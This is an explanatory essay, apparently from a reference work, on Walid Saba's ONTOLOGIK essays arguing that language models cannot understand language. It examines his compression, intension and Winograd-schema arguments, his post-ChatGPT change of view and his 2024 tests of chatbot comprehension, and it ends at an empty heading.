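# Walid Saba's ONTOLOGIK essays and popular criticism of large language models

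## Who is Walid Saba, and what are the ONTOLOGIK essays?

Walid Saba is a computer scientist who works on the meaning of human language. He has argued that computers will not come to understand language by learning from text alone. He makes this argument in ONTOLOGIK, his publication on the essay-hosting website Medium, and in outlets such as the online magazine The Gradient and the blog of *Communications of the ACM* (CACM), the magazine of a large professional society for computing. He mainly criticizes large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

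### Career

Saba received his doctorate in computer science from Carleton University in 1999. He has worked at AT&T Bell Labs, IBM and the American Institutes for Research (AIR), according to the biography printed with his Gradient essay, *Machine Learning Won't Solve Natural Language Understanding* (2021). His paper *A Note on Ontology and Ordinary Language* (2007) lists the institutes' Washington address. He also spent seven years in academia, including time at the American University of Technology in Byblos, Lebanon, where he wrote *Ontology, Types and Semantics* (2006). A paper he presented at KI, the German conference on artificial intelligence, won an award in 2008.

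He co-founded the company Klangoo and was its chief technology officer, then became principal AI scientist at Astound.ai, where he worked on programs that converse with users. By August 2021 he had founded ONTOLOGIK.AI, which shares its name with the Medium publication. In March 2022 he was a senior scientist at the company Sorcero, according to the notes for the Machine Learning Street Talk podcast episode *Dr. Walid Saba 2.0* (2022). By June 2023 he had moved to Northeastern University's Institute for Experiential AI as a senior research scientist. His paper *Reinterpreting 'the Company a Word Keeps'* (2024) and a CACM post from late 2024 both list that affiliation.

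### Language models, symbols and ontologies

An LLM is a neural network, a very large arrangement of simple arithmetic units joined by connections whose strengths are numbers called weights. Developers feed the network text and adjust the weights until it becomes good at predicting the next word, or fragment of a word, from the ones before it. Given "The corner table wants another", the model assigns a probability to every possible next fragment, presumably a much higher one to "beer" than to "lawnmower". To produce text, a program picks a likely fragment, adds it to the end and runs the prediction again.

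Inside the network each word becomes a vector, a list of numbers that can be pictured as a point in a space of many dimensions. Saba explained one way of making such vectors in *What Are Large Language Models?* (2024), a set of written answers that his institute published. For every occurrence of a word in a large body of text, the method collects the *n* words before it and the *n* words after it, then trains a small network on those contexts. Once the network predicts words reasonably well, the weights just before its output supply the vectors. "Apple" and "orange" end up near each other because they appear in similar contexts. This method fits the stand-alone word vectors of the 2010s better than it fits an LLM, which learns its vectors while learning to predict and then reworks them for each passage, so that "apple" in a recipe and "Apple" in a stock report get different vectors. In the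 same answers Saba distinguishes the LLM, which predicts the next word, from the chatbot, a dialogue system built around the LLM that keeps track of the conversation and does some processing of the output.

Researchers call neural networks *subsymbolic* because their knowledge is stored in weights that have no meaning individually. A *symbolic* system stores its knowledge as explicit concepts and rules. Saba illustrated the difference with the example of a person's age in Tyler Wells Lynch's 2023 profile of him, *EAI Researcher: Are Language Models Missing Something?* A database keeps age in a single column, while a neural network spreads it over thousands of artificial neurons. (Researchers can often recover such an attribute by training a second program to read it from the network's activity.) A symbolic system can also store a hierarchy in which an apple is a fruit, a fruit is a plant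 and a plant is a living thing, and use it to infer that an apple is a living thing.

In The Gradient, Saba writes that symbolic methods dominated language research for about three decades but failed to produce systems that worked at scale, and that researchers turned to statistics in the early 1990s. Kenneth Church, a pioneer of that turn, explained its motive by saying that "it is better to do something simple than nothing at all". Saba complains that later researchers mistook this practical expedient for a theory of language. Scientific American describes neural networks as fast and creative but prone to making things up, and symbolic systems as clear and good at reasoning but hard to build for anything as messy as human language. Some successful programs use both, such as the chess program Stockfish, which pairs a neural network with a symbolic tree of allowable moves.

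In computing, an *ontology* is an explicit account of the kinds of things in a domain and how they relate. A hospital's ontology might state that a surgeon is a doctor, that a doctor is a person, and that doctors prescribe drugs to patients. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ontology and Information Systems* gives a popular short definition from 1993, "a specification of a conceptualization". Two hospitals can write different ontologies without either being wrong.

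Saba thinks a single ontology underlies every natural language, and that the task is to discover it. The idea has run through his academic work since at least 2006, when he took up Jerry Hobbs's 1985 remark that the theory of meaning would become nearly trivial if one could assume a theory of the world that matches the way people talk about it. He returned to the remark in *Language and its Commonsense*, a paper he wrote from an ONTOLOGIK.AI address. His ontology is "strongly typed", a term from programming, and he wants commonsense knowledge to follow the same discipline. In a strongly typed program, every value belongs to a declared type, and the computer rejects instructions that don't fit the type, such as dividing a customer's name by three.

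One of his examples is containment. If a glove is in a bag, the glove goes wherever the bag goes. A system that has this rule for containers in general does not have to learn it again for suitcases and drawers, and can use it for planning as well as reading. The idea is attractive, but the near-trivial solutions to several problems that Saba promises in his 2007 abstract depend on "assuming" that the right ontology exists. In 2024 he still described building it as an "ambitious goal".

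### Processing language and understanding it

Much of Saba's popular writing depends on a distinction between natural language processing (NLP) and natural language understanding (NLU), terms that many people use interchangeably. For Saba, NLP is any handling of text by computer, such as summarizing a report, grouping similar documents or picking out the names in an article, while NLU is recovering the one thought that a speaker meant to convey. In *NLU Is Not NLP++*, a post for the CACM blog, he compares counting how often "Trump" appears in headlines to counting the pixels of a certain red in a photograph. He thinks it is secondary that the items being counted are English words. He suggests renaming NLU "Human Thought Understanding" to distinguish it from NLP.

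His best example, in The Gradient, is a question about whether there is a retired BBC reporter who was based in an East European country during the Cold War. To answer it, a computer has to translate the question into SQL, the standard language for querying databases, and Saba lists what the computer must get right to do that.

1. "Retired BBC reporter" has to pick out people who worked as reporters at the BBC and have since retired.
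2. "During the Cold War" has to go with "based". The grammar does not settle this. If the question ended "with membership in the Warsaw Pact" instead, the last phrase would describe the country, and people see this at once because they know that countries join pacts and reporters do not.
3. "A" reporter and "an" East European country have to mean any reporter in any such country. The person asking has no particular reporter or country in mind.

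A small mistake gives a wrong answer that looks right. If the computer checks separately whether someone worked during the Cold War and whether they were ever based in Eastern Europe, it will return a reporter who spent the 1980s in London and moved to Prague in 1995.

Saba ties the distinction to *probably approximately correct* learning, from learning theory. A learner meets this standard if, with probability at least 1 − δ, the rule it has learned is wrong on at most a fraction ε of new cases, where δ and ε are small numbers chosen in advance. Saba says that NLP tasks can tolerate a small error rate and a small chance of exceeding it, but that understanding can't tolerate either, since each step of the BBC query has to be "absolutely correct".

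Saba holds machines to a standard that people don't meet. Even with the BBC query, it is unclear whether a reporter who covered Warsaw for a newspaper in the 1970s and joined the BBC ten years later should count. Saba's wording requires only that the person "also worked" in Eastern Europe, so the reporter seems to qualify, but many people asking the question would mean to exclude him, and a sensible colleague would check. Marjorie McShane, whom Saba cites as an ally, also insists on the difference between NLP and NLU, but she sets a different standard. In *Natural Language Understanding (NLU, not NLP) in Cognitive Systems* (2017), she points out that people do not perfectly understand everything they hear. She wants machines that can settle on the best available interpretation, then decide whether to act on it or wait for more information. That seems closer to how conversation works. Saba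 also calls the evaluation of NLP tasks subjective, which is fair for summaries, but his list includes recognizing names in a text, where a checker can mark most answers right or wrong.

The distinction is more useful as a proposal for testing. In a later CACM post, *Let's Be Objective about Large Language Models*, Saba sorts language tasks by whether their input and output are in a formal language, such as SQL, or an informal one, such as English. Translating English into French or summarizing an English text leaves room for taste, but he argues that translating English into SQL does not, because a wrong query fetches the wrong data. A program that extracts facts from text likewise has to work out that a plastic factory makes plastic while a plastic knife is made of it. On this view, one can test a machine's understanding without first defining understanding.

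### The essays

Saba's popular pieces are short and combative, and they return to a small stock of examples. The main ones, in approximate order, are these:

- **By 2021, CACM blog.** In *Let's Not Forget the 'Science' in 'Computer Science'*, from his time at Astound.ai, Saba claims that treating language understanding as a "data" problem harms computer science by reducing it to programming.
- **By 2021, CACM blog.** *NLU Is Not NLP++*, from the same period, has a programmer's joke in its title: "++" means "plus one". Saba's claim is that understanding is a separate problem, with foundations in logic and the study of cognition, and that better text processing will not add up to it.
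- **Between 2019 and May 2021, Medium.** *Time To Put An End To BERTology* offers three "proofs" that machine learning is irrelevant to language understanding. The essay cites a paper from 2019, and the website Experfy republished it on 12 May 2021.
- **7 August 2021, The Gradient.** *Machine Learning Won't Solve Natural Language Understanding* makes the same case to a wider audience. It was a runner-up for the magazine's first essay prize.
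- **By July 2024, CACM blog.** In *Let's Be Objective about Large Language Models* Saba claims that translation from English into formal queries is the right test of an LLM's competence.
- **Late 2024, CACM blog.** *No Generalization without Understanding and Explanation* treats OpenAI's o1, which came out in September 2024, as the latest model. Saba claims that a system with no explicit model of its subject can neither explain its answers nor extend them reliably to new cases.

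Another ONTOLOGIK essay has its claim for a title: *AI Cannot Ignore Symbolic Logic, and Here's Why*.

The BERTology essay and the Gradient essay are nearly two editions of one text. They share whole passages and make the same three arguments in a different order. For The Gradient, Saba added the history of the statistical turn and the BBC query, cut a passage on small words such as prepositions, and dropped the word "BERTology".

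BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018, and other researchers use "BERTology" for the study of how it works. *When BERT Plays The Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*, also in The Gradient, describes a survey of this literature that grew from about 40 papers in February 2020 to about 150 citations in its final version. Saba uses the word for all statistical and machine-learning approaches to language, so in his title he calls for an end to much more than research on BERT.

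He also made his case in conversations on Machine Learning Street Talk. His first episode, *NLP is not NLU and GPT-3* (November 2020), runs for two hours and 21 minutes and came out two years before ChatGPT. Its list of topics already covers most of the essays' subjects, including the claim that the information needed to understand language "is not in the data".

Researchers still disagree about whether LLMs understand language; the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the field "deeply divided". Saba thinks they don't and has not changed his view since ChatGPT's release, although in *Stochastic LLMs do not Understand Language* (2023) he credits the models with a successful strategy. His central thesis is that speakers leave out whatever they can expect listeners to know, so a system that learns only from their words lacks the knowledge it needs to work out their meaning,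 however much text it has. He holds that this knowledge has to come from an explicit, symbolic account of the world, organized by a single ontology that all languages share.

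## Do his arguments show that machine learning cannot understand language?

Saba is right that speakers leave out shared knowledge, but this shows only that learning from text is hard. In the BERTology and Gradient essays he goes further and calls machine learning irrelevant to understanding. He writes in The Gradient that each of his three proofs is enough on its own to stop "this runaway train". None of them works as a proof, though his observation about missing knowledge does not depend on them.

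### One utterance, one thought

The essays start from the premise that an utterance carries "one and only one thought", which the listener has to recover exactly. This premise combines two claims. The first is that the speaker had a particular thought in mind, which is usually true, although a pun has two meanings on purpose, and a parent who answers "we'll see" may not have decided anything. The second is that a listener can't find the thought by approximate methods, which doesn't follow from the first. For example, a patient usually has one particular illness, and a doctor can still find it by weighing probabilities.

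Saba's academic work suggests the same conclusion. In *On the Winograd Schema Challenge*, Saba (2018) sorts sentences by how hard it is to tell what a pronoun refers to. In "John informed Mary that he passed the exam", gender is enough to show that "he" is John. In "John told Bill that he will not be nominated for the committee", even people need more context. Good test sentences lie between these extremes, with two possible readings, one of which is "more probable" given what people know about the world. In one of his borderline cases, a teenager fires at a policeman, and witnesses say that "he immediately fell down". Most readers will assume that the policeman fell, but a large gun could have knocked the teenager over.

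In a footnote, Saba calls it ironic that people seem to be good at choosing the reading that is, "statistically", most consistent with common sense. If people understand ambiguous sentences this way, then picking the most likely reading doesn't by itself show that a machine lacks understanding.

### The argument from compression

Saba's name for the omission of shared knowledge is the *missing text phenomenon*. A speaker could spell everything out and leave the listener with little to do, or could say little and rely on the listener to fill in the rest. Saba thinks that over about 200,000 years people arrived at a balance that keeps the total work low. He uses the idea to bring together several problems that linguists usually treat under separate labels:

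- "John enjoyed the book" normally means that he enjoyed reading it, although he could have enjoyed writing or selling it.
- In "I read a story about evolution in ten minutes", the reading took ten minutes. If the sentence ends "in the last million years" instead, the phrase describes the evolution.
- "John visited a house on every street" means a different house each time, because a house stands on only one street.
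- "The corner table wants another beer" is about the person sitting there.
- If Dave wants to be a guitarist because "it is a great sounding instrument", then "it" is the guitar, which the sentence never mentions.

This is a good description of why language is difficult for computers. Saba then builds the following argument on it:

1. A machine can learn from data only if the data can be compressed, and the reverse.
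2. Everyday speech is already compressed, so understanding it means uncompressing it.
3. Compressing and uncompressing are opposites.
4. Therefore machine learning and language understanding are "contradictory".

Saba cites two mathematical papers for the link between learning and compression. One is *On statistical learning via the lens of compression* (2016), by Ofir David, Shay Moran and Amir Yehudayoff. The other is a 2019 journal article that began as the preprint *A learning problem that is independent of the set theory ZFC axioms* (2017), by Ben-David, Hrubeš and colleagues. In this field, "compression" means that a learner keeps only a few of the many examples it receives, and a second procedure uses those few to rebuild a rule that fits all the examples.

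Suppose a learner is given a thousand points on a map, each labelled as inside or outside an unknown rectangle whose sides run north–south and east–west. A compression procedure keeps only the northernmost, southernmost, easternmost and westernmost of the points inside. A reconstruction procedure then draws the smallest rectangle around these four. This rectangle classifies all thousand points correctly and can also be used to classify unlabelled ones. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) also uses rectangles as an illustration, and defines a compression scheme as a pair of procedures, one to compress and one to reconstruct. For yes-or-no questions, a family of rules is learnable exactly when it has a compression scheme that keeps a bounded number of examples, however many it is given.

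Ben-David and colleagues studied a learner that sees a random sample and must choose, from a given family of sets, one with close to the highest possible probability under the distribution that produced the sample. They proved that, for a wide range of families, the learner can do this exactly when a certain kind of compression is possible. They explain the compression as a game. Alice receives a finite set of numbers and sends a few of them to Bob, who must name a finite set that contains everything Alice received. With whole numbers, Alice only needs to send the largest. If she has 3, 17 and 42, she sends 42, and Bob names every whole number from 0 to 42.

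When the numbers can be any real numbers between 0 and 1, it is no longer clear that Alice can succeed with a fixed limit on how many she sends. The answer depends on how many sizes of infinity lie between the whole numbers and the real numbers, which the standard axioms of mathematics don't settle. So nobody can prove or disprove that this task is learnable using those axioms. Ben-David and colleagues add that the case "may not arise in practical ML applications".

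The mathematics supports a close link between learning and compression, but not the claim that learning and uncompressing are incompatible. The theorems themselves require uncompressing, which is Bob's half of the game, and his function is called the "decompression" function in the preprint.

The problem is that the premises use "compress" in two senses. In the theorems, it means reducing many examples to a few that determine a rule, while in conversation it means leaving out what the listener already knows. The listener needs that knowledge to fill in what was left out, and learning is one way to get it.

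For example, a café waiter might send orders to the kitchen as strings of 0s and 1s. Half the orders are for coffee, a quarter for tea, an eighth for soup and an eighth for cake. Giving every order a two-digit code uses 2 bits per order, but the waiter can use fewer on average by giving common orders shorter codes.

| Order | Probability | Code | Contribution to average length |
|---|---:|---|---:|
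| Coffee | 1/2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Tea | 1/4 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Soup | 1/8 | 110 | 0.375 |
| Cake | 1/8 | 111 | 0.375 |

The average is 1.75 bits. When "110" arrives, the kitchen looks it up in the table and finds "soup". A computer can build that table by counting past orders, so in this example learning from data provides the table needed to uncompress the message.

Saba could reply that the kitchen can build the table only if someone wrote out past orders in full. If it had seen only strings of digits, no amount of counting would reveal that "110" means soup. Similarly, people may leave the same things out of *every* text, so those things would never appear in a model's training data. William Benzon considered this possibility in *An interesting formal argument…* (2021), on his blog New Savanna. He suggested that what one text omits may be present in another. Nobody talking about Dave explains that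 guitarists play guitars, but many other texts mention guitarists and guitars together.

Benzon left open whether a model could use such information. He had seen GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, supply relevant facts that were missing from a Jerry Seinfeld routine, but also make "hilarious mistakes". Some knowledge may be too obvious for anyone to write down. Experiments are needed to find out how much of it there is and how much a model can infer anyway.

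Saba also describes speech as "highly (if not optimally) compressed", but English text still has patterns to learn. Ordinary file compressors shrink it by more than half, and optimally compressed text would look like random characters.

At the other extreme, some AI researchers equate compression with understanding. Any program that predicts text can also compress it, and Ilya Sutskever, a leading designer of these models, has argued that predicting the end of a detective story well requires some grasp of its facts and motives. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, agree that compression and understanding are linked but deny that they are the same thing. Johannes Kepler compressed two decades of planetary observations into three laws. A stenographer could also have shortened the records by copying them in shorthand, but would have learned nothing about planets.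 For Queloz and Beckmann, understanding is a mental model of how the parts of a subject relate, and compression is a by-product of having one. That seems right. A model's success at compressing text doesn't prove that it understands the text, and certainly doesn't prove that it fails to understand it.

### The argument from intension

The next argument uses an old distinction from logic. "16" and "the square root of 256" have the same value, or *extension*, but they present it differently, so they have different *intensions*. Saba argues as follows:

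1. In language, two expressions with the same value are not always interchangeable.
2. Neural networks work only with values, in the form of numbers.
3. Therefore they can't represent the difference between such expressions, and much of language is beyond them.

Saba is right about language. In his example, Mary teaches her little brother that 7 + 9 is 16. That doesn't mean she taught him that 7 + 9 is the square root of 256, since he may never have heard of square roots. Similarly, a pupil can wonder whether Aristotle was the tutor of Alexander the Great without wondering whether Aristotle was Aristotle.

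Saba is wrong about networks because he confuses the value of an expression with the numbers that a network uses to represent it. A language model receives the words of an expression, not its value. "The square root of 256" enters as a series of word fragments, each with its own vector, and "16" enters as something else, so the model has to learn that the two are equal, if it ever does. A weak model is therefore more likely to miss that they are equal than to miss that they differ. The use of numbers cannot be an obstacle in itself either, since a computer running Saba's symbolic system would also store every symbol as a number.

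In the BERTology essay, Saba adds that a network loses the structure of its input when it combines several vectors into one. The number 10 might have come from 2 × 5 or from 8 + 1 + 1, and the 10 alone doesn't show which. He blames this loss for adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered, often slightly, to make a network fail. The arithmetic is correct, but models like BERT don't reduce a sentence to a single number. They keep a separate vector for each fragment of the sentence, along with information about its position. The network may still lose detail as it mixes these vectors, but one would have to measure how much.

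A model also needs to identify when one expression can replace the other, as well as keep the two apart. A competent reader will accept the swap in "16 is an even number" and reject it in the sentence about Mary. Only testing can show whether a model can do this, and Saba himself turned to testing chatbots in 2024.

### The argument from statistics

The remaining argument is about a single sentence: "The trophy did not fit in the suitcase because it was too small." Here "it" is the suitcase, but if "big" replaces "small", "it" becomes the trophy. Hector Levesque proposed such pairs, called Winograd schemas, as a test of machine understanding. Saba's reasoning runs like this:

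1. Opposites such as "big" and "small" occur in the same contexts with equal probability.
2. The two versions of the sentence are therefore "statistically equivalent".
3. "It" refers to different things in them, so statistics can't determine what "it" means.
4. A system could get around this only by seeing some 40 million variants of the sentence, which is not feasible.

It is doubtful that opposites such as "big" and "small" are equally common. The references in a revised version of Saba's Winograd paper include N. Kostic's *Distributional Asymmetries of English Antonyms in Language Use* (2017), whose title suggests that opposites are used differently. Even if "big" and "small" were equally common, the argument would fail, because a language model uses the probability of a word *given the words before it*.

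Trieu Trinh and Quoc Le used this in 2018. They replaced "it" with each candidate in turn and used a language model to estimate how probable the rest of the sentence was. The percentages below are invented to illustrate the method.

| Beginning of the sentence | "is too big" | "is too small" |
|---|---:|---:|
| The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because the trophy… | 3% | 1% |
| The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because the suitcase… | 1% | 3% |

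"Big" and "small" are equally common across the two rows, as Saba says, but the method still picks the trophy for "big" and the suitcase for "small". Trinh and Le reported 63.7% accuracy on Winograd schemas and 70% on a separate set of pronoun problems.

Saba (2018) replied to them in *Is there a 'Simple' Machine Learning Method for Commonsense Reasoning?*, where he gives the 40 million figure as "40+ million" combinations without showing how he calculated it. Both popular essays attribute the number to "a rough calculation", also without showing it, while the revised Winograd paper gives "hundreds of millions" of examples from "simple calculations". For example, 1,000 objects, 1,000 containers and 40 combinations of the smaller words would give 40 million, but this is a guess at how he reached the figure.

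Whatever the numbers were, multiplying them makes sense only if a learner has to start again for every combination, so that knowing about trophies in suitcases doesn't help with laptops in bags. Saba believes a network does have to start again, because it has no explicit hierarchy in which suitcases and bags are both containers. He anticipates the reply that similar words have similar vectors. His answer is that in GloVe, a set of word vectors from the 2010s, "winner" is very close to "trophy", although winners don't go in suitcases. This is a fair criticism of crude word vectors, and it shows that similarity can mislead. But the 40 million figure depends on a network carrying nothing over from one word to another, and the example doesn't show that.

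Saba also claims in the BERTology essay that function words, the small grammatical words such as "because", "although" and "the", have the same probability in every context, and that statistical systems must therefore discard them as "stop-words". Many older programs for searching and sorting documents did discard them, but language models predict them just as they predict any other word. For example, "of" is far more likely after "in front" than after "the". Trinh and Le's formula, which Saba copies out in his reply, contains "doesn't", "in", "because" and "the". He claims there that changing "because" to "although" would leave the probabilities nearly the same, but he reports no measurements.

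Saba's best objection to Trinh and Le uses the sentence about Dave the guitarist. Their method chooses between nouns in the sentence, and "guitar" isn't one of them, so Saba calls the necessary probabilities "undefined". This is a limit of that method, but a language model can answer with words that aren't in the sentence. If asked which instrument Dave means, it can answer "guitar".

Results on the Winograd Schema Challenge are hard to reconcile with Saba's conclusion. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) gives the history of the test. People score about 95%, and guessing between the two candidates gives 50%.

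| Date | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Competition with 60 pronoun problems | Best system 58% |
| 2018 | WNLI, a test based on Winograd schemas | BERT-based systems no better than always giving the commonest answer |
| May 2019 | WSC273, a set of 273 schema sentences | 72.5% |
| June 2019 | WNLI | 89.0% |
| November 2019 | WSC273 | 90.1% |

Most of the other entrants in 2016 used hand-coded knowledge, an approach closer to Saba's, and they did no better than chance on the new problems. The later gains came from large language models, some of which had extra training on similar questions. By August 2021, when Saba wrote that statistics could not "even approximate" semantics, models had been scoring around 90% on his chosen kind of sentence for nearly two years.

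But high scores don't show that the models had common sense. Kocijan and colleagues, who include creators of the test, say that solving Winograd schemas is no substitute for commonsense reasoning. Other researchers found that 37 of the 273 sentences could be solved by simple word association. In one, a tree falls through a roof and "it" needs to be "repaired", a word that goes with roofs much more often than with trees. Yanai Elazar and colleagues blamed the high scores on lenient scoring, leftover clues in the sentences and knowledge that had leaked in from the training text. When they corrected for these, the models' scores dropped significantly. The trophy sentence is now an especially poor test because hundreds of articles have quoted it.

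In 2011, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned Ernest Davis, one of the test's creators, that engineers would solve the schemas by clever brute force without solving understanding. Saba would have had a better argument if he had said the same. Instead, he made a claim about scores, predicting that purely statistical systems would be unable to pass good Winograd sentences.

### Published responses

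Few people seem to have answered either essay in writing. The Gradient essay won a runner-up prize, but the prize came with no published assessment of the proofs. In a post two days after the essay appeared, Benzon called himself "very sympathetic" to the argument and shared Saba's complaint about how the field trains its researchers. He also said that the mathematics was beyond him and that he was relying on Saba's account of it, so he didn't examine the step from the theorems to language. No NLP researcher appears to have written a detailed reply.

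Saba had more chance to make his case on the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk. He was already making the compression argument in his first interview there, in November 2020, nine months before the Gradient essay. According to one chapter heading, language understanding "is about decoding and not compression". Another chapter title contains an obvious objection, that the trend seems to favor fewer rules, not more.

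By the second interview, in March 2022, the hosts were calling him "perhaps the most outspoken critic" of BERTology. In their summary, he compared training language models to memorizing infinity with a giant lookup table. Metacast's reading list for the episode includes the 2019 learnability article and Kocijan and colleagues' history of the Winograd test. Machine Learning Street Talk also recorded an episode with Saba and the computational linguist Guy Emerson, which may be the closest thing to a public exchange between Saba and a researcher in the field he criticized.

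## What changed after ChatGPT, and do language models still fail his tests?

In his 2021 Gradient essay, Saba wrote that data-driven methods were "not even relevant" to understanding language. After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, he began to treat the success of these methods as a discovery about language, and he wanted to repeat it with symbols instead of weights. He still denied that language models understand what they read.

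### The change of view

Machine Learning Street Talk (MLST) released another interview with Saba about two weeks after ChatGPT's launch. According to the episode description of MLST's *Why machines will never rule the world* (2022), he admired how much language models had learned about language from text alone. He doubted that the logician Richard Montague and the AI pioneers Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy could have matched it by hand, even with a thousand bright engineers. One segment is titled "Walid's change of heart". Saba also objected to the word "never" in a book that argues human-level AI is impossible.

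The next year, Saba (2023) went further in *Towards Explainable and Language-Agnostic LLMs*, calling the abilities of GPT-4 a theoretical milestone as well as a computational one. He wrote that decades of top-down research had failed because nobody had established principles of language to start from, whereas working upward from text had produced impressive results in little more than ten years. He now found John Searle's Chinese Room thought experiment "somewhat irrelevant". In it, a person produces good Chinese answers by following rules for symbols he doesn't understand. Saba replied that anyone who masters the syntax of a language learns a good deal of its meaning in the process.

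Saba's largest concession is about common sense. He had held that the knowledge speakers leave out is not in the data, but in 2023 he wrote that "quite a bit of commonsense knowledge" is encoded in everyday language and that a machine can recover it from there. He does not explain in either of his 2023 papers where his earlier proofs went wrong.

Saba kept three complaints. One is that nobody can explain a network's output, because the output doesn't show which numbers produced it, while a symbolic program keeps a record of its steps. But a computer can also record every intermediate number in a network. Those numbers have no obvious meaning, so explaining the output is hard, but not impossible.

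Another complaint is that LLMs can "never" separate fact from falsehood, since they treat all the text they learn from alike. This claim has held up poorly. In *Belief in the Machine*, Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) tested whether models can tell fact, belief and knowledge apart. The published version covers 24 models and 13,000 questions. The newer models correctly judged 91.1% of true statements and 91.5% of false ones, according to Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025). These scores are far from perfect, but a model that could not separate fact from falsehood would not score this well on both.

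The remaining complaint is that the models draw wrong inferences from what they read, and most of his later work is about that.

These views differ somewhat from those of the critics Saba is usually grouped with. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and probably the best-known skeptic of LLMs, recalls in *Has Sam Altman gone full Gary Marcus?* suggesting in March 2022 that deep learning might be approaching a wall and that general intelligence would need a new paradigm. Saba also wants a new paradigm, but he thinks GPT-4 showed an obvious jump in quality once models had crossed "some threshold of scale". He agrees with the linguist Noam Chomsky that LLMs don't explain how language works. But he told Lynch that "anybody doing top-down is playing God", and he lists Chomsky's inborn universal grammar among the top-down theories that began from nothing established.

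### An ontology from what people can sensibly say

Saba's alternative is to work upward from language, as LLMs do, but to store the results as explicit symbols. He takes the method from the philosopher Fred Sommers, who proposed in 1963 that people know a word when they know what they can sensibly say with it. "Delicious apple" is sensible, even of a sour apple, and "delicious Thursday" is not. The procedure has four steps:

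1. List some things and some properties.
2. For each pair, decide whether people can sensibly apply the property to the thing.
3. For each property, collect the set of things it applies to.
4. Compare the sets. If one lies wholly inside another, it marks a narrower kind of thing.

Saba's own illustration uses the properties "old", "heavy", "hungry" and "articulate". Here they are applied to four nouns.

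| | Old | Heavy | Hungry | Articulate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Dog | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Car | yes | yes | no | no |
| Rumor | yes | no | no | no |

Each column's set contains the one to its right, which gives the hierarchy in Saba's paper, in which humans are living things, living things are physical objects, and physical objects are entities. He then restates each finding as a relation between two things. A hungry dog is a dog *in a state of* hunger, and an articulate teacher *has the property of* articulation. He believes a short list of such relations works for every language.

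With this hierarchy, a program could work out what a waiter means by "the loud omelet wants a beer". Only people want things, and an omelet is not a kind of person, so the program looks up the most salient relation between people and omelets. That relation is "eat", so it interprets the sentence as "the loud person eating the omelet wants a beer". This is neat, but finding the most salient relation is difficult because it can change with context. If one cook says the sentence to another, "the loud omelet" may mean the person frying it.

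The bigger difficulty is step 2. People also speak of heavy silences and hungry flames, and someone has to keep these out of the table. That requires knowing which uses are literal, and the ontology was supposed to supply much of that knowledge. Saba's solution is to give GPT-4 a sentence with a gap, such as "Das Kapital was a very [MASK] book", and ask for 25 plausible ways to fill it. He notes the irony. If GPT-4's answers are good enough to build an ontology from, it already has much of the knowledge in question; otherwise, the ontology will contain its mistakes.

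The 2023 papers also contain a formula for how similar two concepts are, but it is flawed because it ignores properties the concepts don't share. Each property has a weight for how typical it is of a concept. Suppose popularity has a weight of 0.75 for books and 0.72 for publications, and controversy has weights of 0.73 and 0.71. The formula scores each shared property as one minus the difference between its weights, giving 0.97 and 0.98, and averages the scores to 0.975. If a book and a politician shared only popularity, at the same weight, the formula would count them as identical. *Reinterpreting 'the Company a Word Keeps'*, Saba's draft of May 2024, uses standard similarity measures instead, one of which penalizes unshared properties.

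None of these papers describes a working system. In 2023 Saba left applying his method to language understanding for future work. According to its introduction, the 2024 draft will show that symbolic vectors beat current ones on a well-known test of word similarity, but it reports no scores. The draft says experiments are under way and the work is at an "early stage".

### The 2024 tests

In *LLMs' Understanding of Natural Language Revealed*, Saba (2024) argues that people have been wrong to test chatbots by the text they generate, which will always impress because chatbots were built to generate text. He proposes giving the model a short passage and asking what the passage means. This is a sensible idea, and he applies it to six phenomena that linguists and philosophers have studied for decades. The table gives one example of each.

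| Phenomenon | Passage | Answer that Saba marks wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Intension | Mary tells her friends something about Madrid | She told them something about the capital of Spain |
| Knowledge and belief | Sara believes everything Galileo says | Sara knows that Mars rotates on its axis |
| Copredication | Everyone enjoys a dinner that took forever to prepare | The dinner they sat through is what took forever to prepare |
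| Adjectives | John gives Mary a watch, a "generous" gift | The gift is generous |
| Metonymy | A passenger calls a taxi friendly | The vehicle is friendly |
| Pronouns | "He" may or may not have read the thesis that John wrote; John is talking with Dr. Smith | "He" is John |

The paper has about 30 examples, and Saba marks every one as a failure. He chose the passages, wrote the questions and graded the answers himself. He doesn't say how many other passages he tried, how often the same question got a better answer, or how people would have done. His comments refer only to "the LLM", without naming a model. One comment, about Australia beating Canada at soccer, appears word for word under two headings. Examples like these can show that a kind of error occurs, but not that it is common, let alone unavoidable.

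Several of the marks are also doubtful. In one passage John knows Maria, a talented dancer, and the model concludes that John knows a dancer. Saba objects that John may not be aware that Maria dances. But "John knows a dancer" can mean either that John knows someone he would describe as a dancer, or that someone he knows is a dancer, whether or not he is aware of it. The second reading is surely more natural. If a man's friend is secretly a bank robber, the man knows a bank robber. A database would also use the second reading. Saba's favorite test of understanding is translating a question into a query, and a correct query for "Who knows a dancer?" would return John.

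Philosophers call the two readings *de dicto* and *de re*. Saba knows the distinction well and lists it among the tests still to be done. It also affects his Madrid example, because anyone who tells her friends about Madrid has told them about the capital of Spain, whether or not she knows that Madrid is the capital. He is stricter about adjectives than English grammar is. In the 2023 paper, he asked what "informed" modifies in "Mary gave a very informed talk" and marked the model wrong for answering "talk".

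Other errors are real. When he said that Madrid is the capital of Spain and asked whether he could swap the two in "John thinks Madrid was not always the capital of Spain", the model agreed and produced "John thinks Madrid was not always Madrid." In the May 2024 draft, Devon knows that every client is a student, and Olga is a client. The models concluded that Devon knows Olga is a student, which follows only if he also knows that she is a client. No generous reading rescues either answer. (The same draft has a prompt that makes Socrates the tutor of Alexander the Great. It was Aristotle, so there the question was at fault as well.)

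The wording of a question can also cause a failure. In 2023 Saba asked for a list of "all entities mentioned" in a sentence that begins "The city of Barcelona celebrated", then faulted the model for leaving out the football club and the voters, which the sentence implies but doesn't mention.

### "Never"

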